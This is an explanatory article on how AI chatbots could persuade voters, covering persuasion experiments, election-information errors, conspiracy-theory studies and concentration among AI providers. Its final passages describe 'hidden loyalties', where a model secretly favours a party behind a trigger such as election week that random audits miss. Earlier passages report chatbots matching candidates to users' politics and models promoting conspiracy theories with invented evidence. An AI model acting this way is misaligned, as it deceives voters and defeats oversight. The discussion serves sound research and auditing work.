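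The inputs come from different studies. Hackenburg and colleagues measured AI's effect at roughly 13 points in contests against debaters, and the 40% comes from their earlier work with other models and topics. The tenth is an assumption. One experiment provides both of the measured numbers. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had a chatbot argue that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. Support rose by about 13 points, and about 5 of those remained after five weeks. But on an index that averaged three related questions, 57% of the effect remained, so the 40% depends partly on how researchers measure opinion.

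Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter most.

| Assumptions | Average shift after a month (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI reaches a tenth of the population | 0.52 |
| The same, but AI is twice as persuasive | 1.04 |
| AI reaches half the population | 2.6 |
| AI reaches everyone | 5.2 |
| AI reaches everyone, but 40% of conversations push the other way | 1.04 |
| AI reaches everyone every month, and the effects add up | 8.7 |

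Doubling the AI's persuasiveness only doubles the result, whereas its reach can grow tenfold. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes the same point about online content: the most widely seen messages often reach tens or hundreds of times more people than typical ones, but the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive. Direction matters even more, because if half the conversations pushed people one way and half the other, the average opinion would not move, however many people changed their minds.

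The last row assumes that each monthly conversation adds its full 13 points to whatever remains of the earlier effects. The total then settles at 8.7 points just before each new conversation and 21.7 just after it. With weekly conversations, the same formula gives 68 points, but someone who starts at 50 on a scale that ends at 100 can move up by only 50, so the effects can't simply add up at that rate. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, note that researchers and pundits generally accept that the effects of partisan media fade after one exposure and accumulate over several, but television is a poor guide to the effects of a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations.

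Experiments in which Costello and colleagues had AI argue for and against conspiracy theories hint at how daily use might affect people. Those who used AI often were harder to sway in either direction, while those who trusted AI were easier to sway. Talking to an AI that promoted a conspiracy theory also increased people's trust in AI. Daily use probably makes some people more resistant and others more trusting.

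### Why sceptics expect little

In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) argue that fears about AI and elections go beyond the evidence, mostly for reasons that have little to do with AI. Changing many minds is hard with any tool. A review of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In a later experiment, a campaign showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effect. Lack of money can't explain these results, since American campaigns and interest groups spent more than $15 billion on the 2024 elections.

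Part of the explanation comes from the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who argues that people are much less gullible than most of us assume. They compare what they hear with what they already know and want, and mostly reject what doesn't fit. As an example, Simon and Altay cite a study in which hearing false statements by Donald Trump repeatedly made Republicans believe them more but Democrats believe them less. They also cite an analysis of more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people are good at spotting false news and tend to be too suspicious of true news.

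That last finding may not apply to conversations with AI, because participants in the persuasion experiments could not tell which of the AI's many claims were false.

Hackenburg and colleagues, who used AI to persuade people to sign petitions, think the main obstacle to using it this way may be getting people to engage with it at all. If several organizations have persuasive AI, their efforts will also partly cancel out. But such cancellation can't explain the results of the field experiments, because each compared voters a campaign had contacted with voters it hadn't, and both groups faced the same rival campaigns. More likely, one more message has little effect on people who have already heard hundreds.

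Simon and Altay allow that mass persuasion sometimes works very well. When Queen Elizabeth II died in 2022, people quickly accepted that she was dead. Most people also accept what geologists say about how the continents formed, though it is counterintuitive. They believe these things because they trust journalists or scientists on these subjects, and because those sources agree with each other. A campaign ad has neither advantage. People might trust an assistant they had relied on for years, and if all the popular assistants gave the same answer, it would also have the advantage of agreement. The sceptics' evidence is therefore strong evidence that partisan strangers persuade few people, but weaker evidence that a trusted adviser would fail to.

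### What a changed mind costs

A chatbot can only persuade people who talk to it, and recruiting them costs money. Chen and colleagues spent $199.74 advertising a chatbot on Meta's platforms, and 55 people wrote it at least one message, which comes to $3.68 per conversation including computing. If 5% of people stay persuaded, each persuaded voter takes 20 conversations and costs $74. Paying people through a survey platform lowered the cost to $48, compared with an estimated $100 for ordinary video advertising.

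The comparison is much kinder to the chatbot than it looks. It assumes that the chatbot works as well on the public as on survey participants, but that a video works only 1% as well. The 1% was the lowest guess among the 12 experts whom Chen and colleagues consulted. The median guess was 14%, which would bring the cost of video advertising down to about $7 per persuaded voter. Applying the same 14% to the cheapest chatbot method would raise its cost to about $340. (People who choose to talk to a chatbot probably pay more attention than people waiting for an ad to end, so the right discount for the chatbot may be smaller.)

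The chatbot was also hard to scale up. When the ads offered $1 for a conversation, 8,253 people saw them and 73 wrote at least two messages. At that rate, showing the ads to 130 million Americans would win about 57,000 votes, or fewer than one for every 2,000 people who saw them. Newer models are more persuasive, but this doesn't make people more likely to click on the ad.

These costs fall on someone who has to find an audience, but the company behind a popular assistant already has one. When a user asks the assistant to explain a ballot measure, the company pays nothing for advertising, and the user has already decided to listen. The company, or anyone who had secretly altered its model, could therefore persuade people without having to find an audience, the obstacle that most reassures the sceptics.

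### What happened in recent elections

In January 2024, up to 20,000 New Hampshire voters received automated calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. Even so, Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* reports that the Alan Turing Institute found no significant evidence that AI had altered election results that year. *Countdown to the Midterms* (Linzer and Harper, 2025) agrees that the feared catastrophe did not happen but warns against mistaking this for stability.

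The warning was reasonable, because people then began to use AI differently. In Marketplace's *Voters weigh doing their election homework with AI* (2026), the political scientist Yamil Velez describes a shift from using AI to generate content to using it as a personal adviser. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, 21% of adults told the pollster AP-NORC that they used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, according to Pointer's *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (2026). Only 12% would ask it how to vote, and 10% would ask about registration. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* mentions another survey, in which two in five Americans said they had used AI tools to search for election information. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) reports that in March, 63% said they would be uncomfortable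 letting a chatbot help them choose a candidate. AI's political reach is thus larger than the tenth in the sum, but far from universal.

NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes a test of seven chatbots conducted for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9% of their answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Microsoft Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results through the ordinary website.

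If 12% of adults each asked one question about how to vote, and 5.9% of the answers could mislead them, then about one adult in 140 would get such an answer. Some of these errors would also affect voters of every party the same way, because anyone who believed them might miss the chance to vote. Claude gave registration deadlines for Michigan that were too late, and AFP reports that Google's Gemini did the same with the deadline for requesting a mail-in ballot in Pennsylvania. These errors look unintentional, and people could find the right dates on an official website. Even so, such errors show that a widely used assistant could reduce turnout without changing anyone's opinions.

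Chatbots mostly followed the user's politics when suggesting candidates. NPR tested five chatbots while posing as a liberal, an independent and a conservative voter. All five at first refused to recommend anyone, but when the voter claimed to be in a hurry, four listed candidates who matched the voter's stated politics. A behavioral researcher in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) worries that such users end up more confident without having learned much. Like flattery, matching candidates to each voter's politics doesn't move voters in a common direction.

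None of these tests measured whether a chatbot changed anyone's vote, but controlled experiments suggest that one could. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) summarizes experiments in three countries in which short AI dialogues shifted voters' preferences, with part of the effect lasting more than a month. In a real election, nobody knows how the same people would have voted without the chatbot, so a shift of half a percentage point would be almost impossible to detect in the results.

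### A few advisers for a billion people

More than a billion people now use AI. In the United States, about half of adults use chatbots and roughly a quarter use them daily, according to a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey cited in States United's *AI and Elections* (2026). The market is also concentrated. The seven chatbots tested for Innovating for the Public Good came from only five companies, and three of the seven were Google's.

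Competition between persuaders may protect people less than the sceptics hope if the rivals all depend on the same supplier. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a company can favour one side by deciding which positions its models will argue for, even if both sides have equal access. Suppose two campaigns use the same model, and it produces forceful arguments for one but only cautious summaries for the other. Their efforts would no longer cancel out, even though the campaigns would still appear to compete.

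Chatbots from different companies can also make the same mistakes because they draw on the same web pages. Campaigns and influence operations now write material for chatbots to find and repeat, which is called generative engine optimization. A policy expert told NPR that a chatbot's answer about a candidate may simply reflect "who worked hardest to get into it". In late October 2026, the monitoring company NewsGuard asked AI tools about a fabricated allegation against a Texas Senate candidate that looked like Russian disinformation. Google's AI Overviews, Gemini and Copilot all repeated it. After fact-checkers had widely debunked the story, AFP found that the tools cited the fact-checkers instead. Shared sources can therefore spread corrections too, provided that somebody outside the system publishes them.

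The outside material that readers would use to check a chatbot's answers may get worse. *AI Information Synthesis and Content Polarization* (2026) uses an economic model in which readers choose between AI summaries and publishers' work. In the model, summaries can give readers a more balanced picture while making publishers' remaining content more polarized, perhaps because publishers can no longer compete on balance.

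AI can also influence people who never consult it, through accounts that pretend to be human. *Artificial Influence* (2023) argues that such accounts could distort people's sense of what others believe, and that people tend to conform to the views around them. If 30 of the 100 people on a local forum support a proposal, adding 100 fake supporters raises apparent support to 65%. This doesn't require winning an argument, and people who ignore political messages may still notice what their neighbors seem to think.

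*AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) warns that if many groups use advanced persuasion tools, society could splinter into isolated communities that barely talk to each other. There would be no single false world and no one would control the whole population, though life inside one of those communities might resemble the film more closely than society as a whole would.

So far, the systems behave very differently from one another. ChatGPT and Claude differed about threefold in how often they misinformed voters, and experiments on conspiracy theories have found a much larger difference between models.

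### Conspiracy theories

In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) used AI to argue against conspiracy theories that were only days old. They recruited Americans who suspected a conspiracy behind the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 or the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. After participants talked with the AI, their belief fell by about 7 points more than in a control group. The conversation also reduced belief more than a list of the known facts did. Few facts were available after the attack on Trump, so the AI relied more on asking questions and pointing out that an unanswered question is not evidence of a plot.

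The effect on later beliefs was mixed. When police caught a second would-be assassin near Trump two months later, people who had talked to the debunking AI were less likely to think the truth would stay hidden. After Kirk's death, the same kind of conversation had no detectable effect on beliefs about a later attack on a church in Michigan, though it slightly reduced the general tendency to believe in conspiracies.

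In experiments where AI argued for or against conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues found that it could promote them about as well as it could debunk them. In the last experiment, they told four newer models to promote a theory and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. A population that uses several companies' models is therefore harder to push one way, as long as the companies make different choices.

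The participants also wrote a social media post about their theory and said whether they would share it. After the AI had argued against the theory, the proportion who would post in its favor fell by 24 percentage points. After the AI had argued for it, the proportion rose by 9 points at most, which could have been chance. People seem to be more careful about what they repeat in public than about what they privately believe. These were mock posts, so real behavior may differ. But if people are reluctant to pass on a falsehood, whoever wants everyone to believe it has to deliver it to each person separately, which makes reaching a whole population much harder.

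### What would close the system or keep it open

The psychologist David Rand, one of Costello's co-authors, advises people to put the same question to several models and ask about any differences, Marketplace reports. How much this helps depends on whether the models are independent. Suppose each of three models has a one in ten chance of repeating a particular falsehood. If their errors are independent, all three will repeat it only once in 1,000 times. If they all rely on the same article, they may all repeat it one time in ten, and their agreement will make it more convincing. Assistants from different companies don't provide independent opinions if they are built on the same underlying model.

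Telling people that they are talking to a machine seems to do little to protect them from its arguments. In the immigration experiment, Chen and colleagues had the chatbot introduce itself as an AI to some participants and as a human to others, and it was equally persuasive to both groups. Labels would be more useful against fake crowds, because people would be less likely to mistake 100 accounts marked as machines for 100 neighbors. It would also help if companies disclosed how they train their models and choose their sources, which they mostly keep to themselves.

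People can check for themselves whether a polling station is closed or food is cheap, but for a registration deadline or a distant war they depend on other people's reports. Only 20% of Americans say it is easy to verify whether information from AI is accurate, according to AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026). Newspapers, election offices and fact-checkers make checking easier, but only if they have their own sources. If reporters and officials came to rely on the same few AI models as the public, they could all miss the same error.

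The hardest case is a hidden loyalty, in which a model secretly favors some person, company or government while appearing neutral. An auditor can look for one by sending the model pairs of questions that differ only in a candidate's name, or by posing as different kinds of voter, as NPR did. This works if the bias appears often. But if it appears in only one conversation in 10,000, 1,000 random tests have less than a 10% chance of catching it, and an auditor would need about 30,000 for a 95% chance. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 10,000 biased ones.

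Random testing could fail completely if the loyalty depended on a trigger, such as the week of an election or a particular kind of user. Such selective behavior can arise even without a conspirator, as it did in the model that Williams and colleagues trained. To find a hidden loyalty of this kind, auditors would need to examine the training data and the model's internal workings, which at present they can usually do only with the developer's permission.
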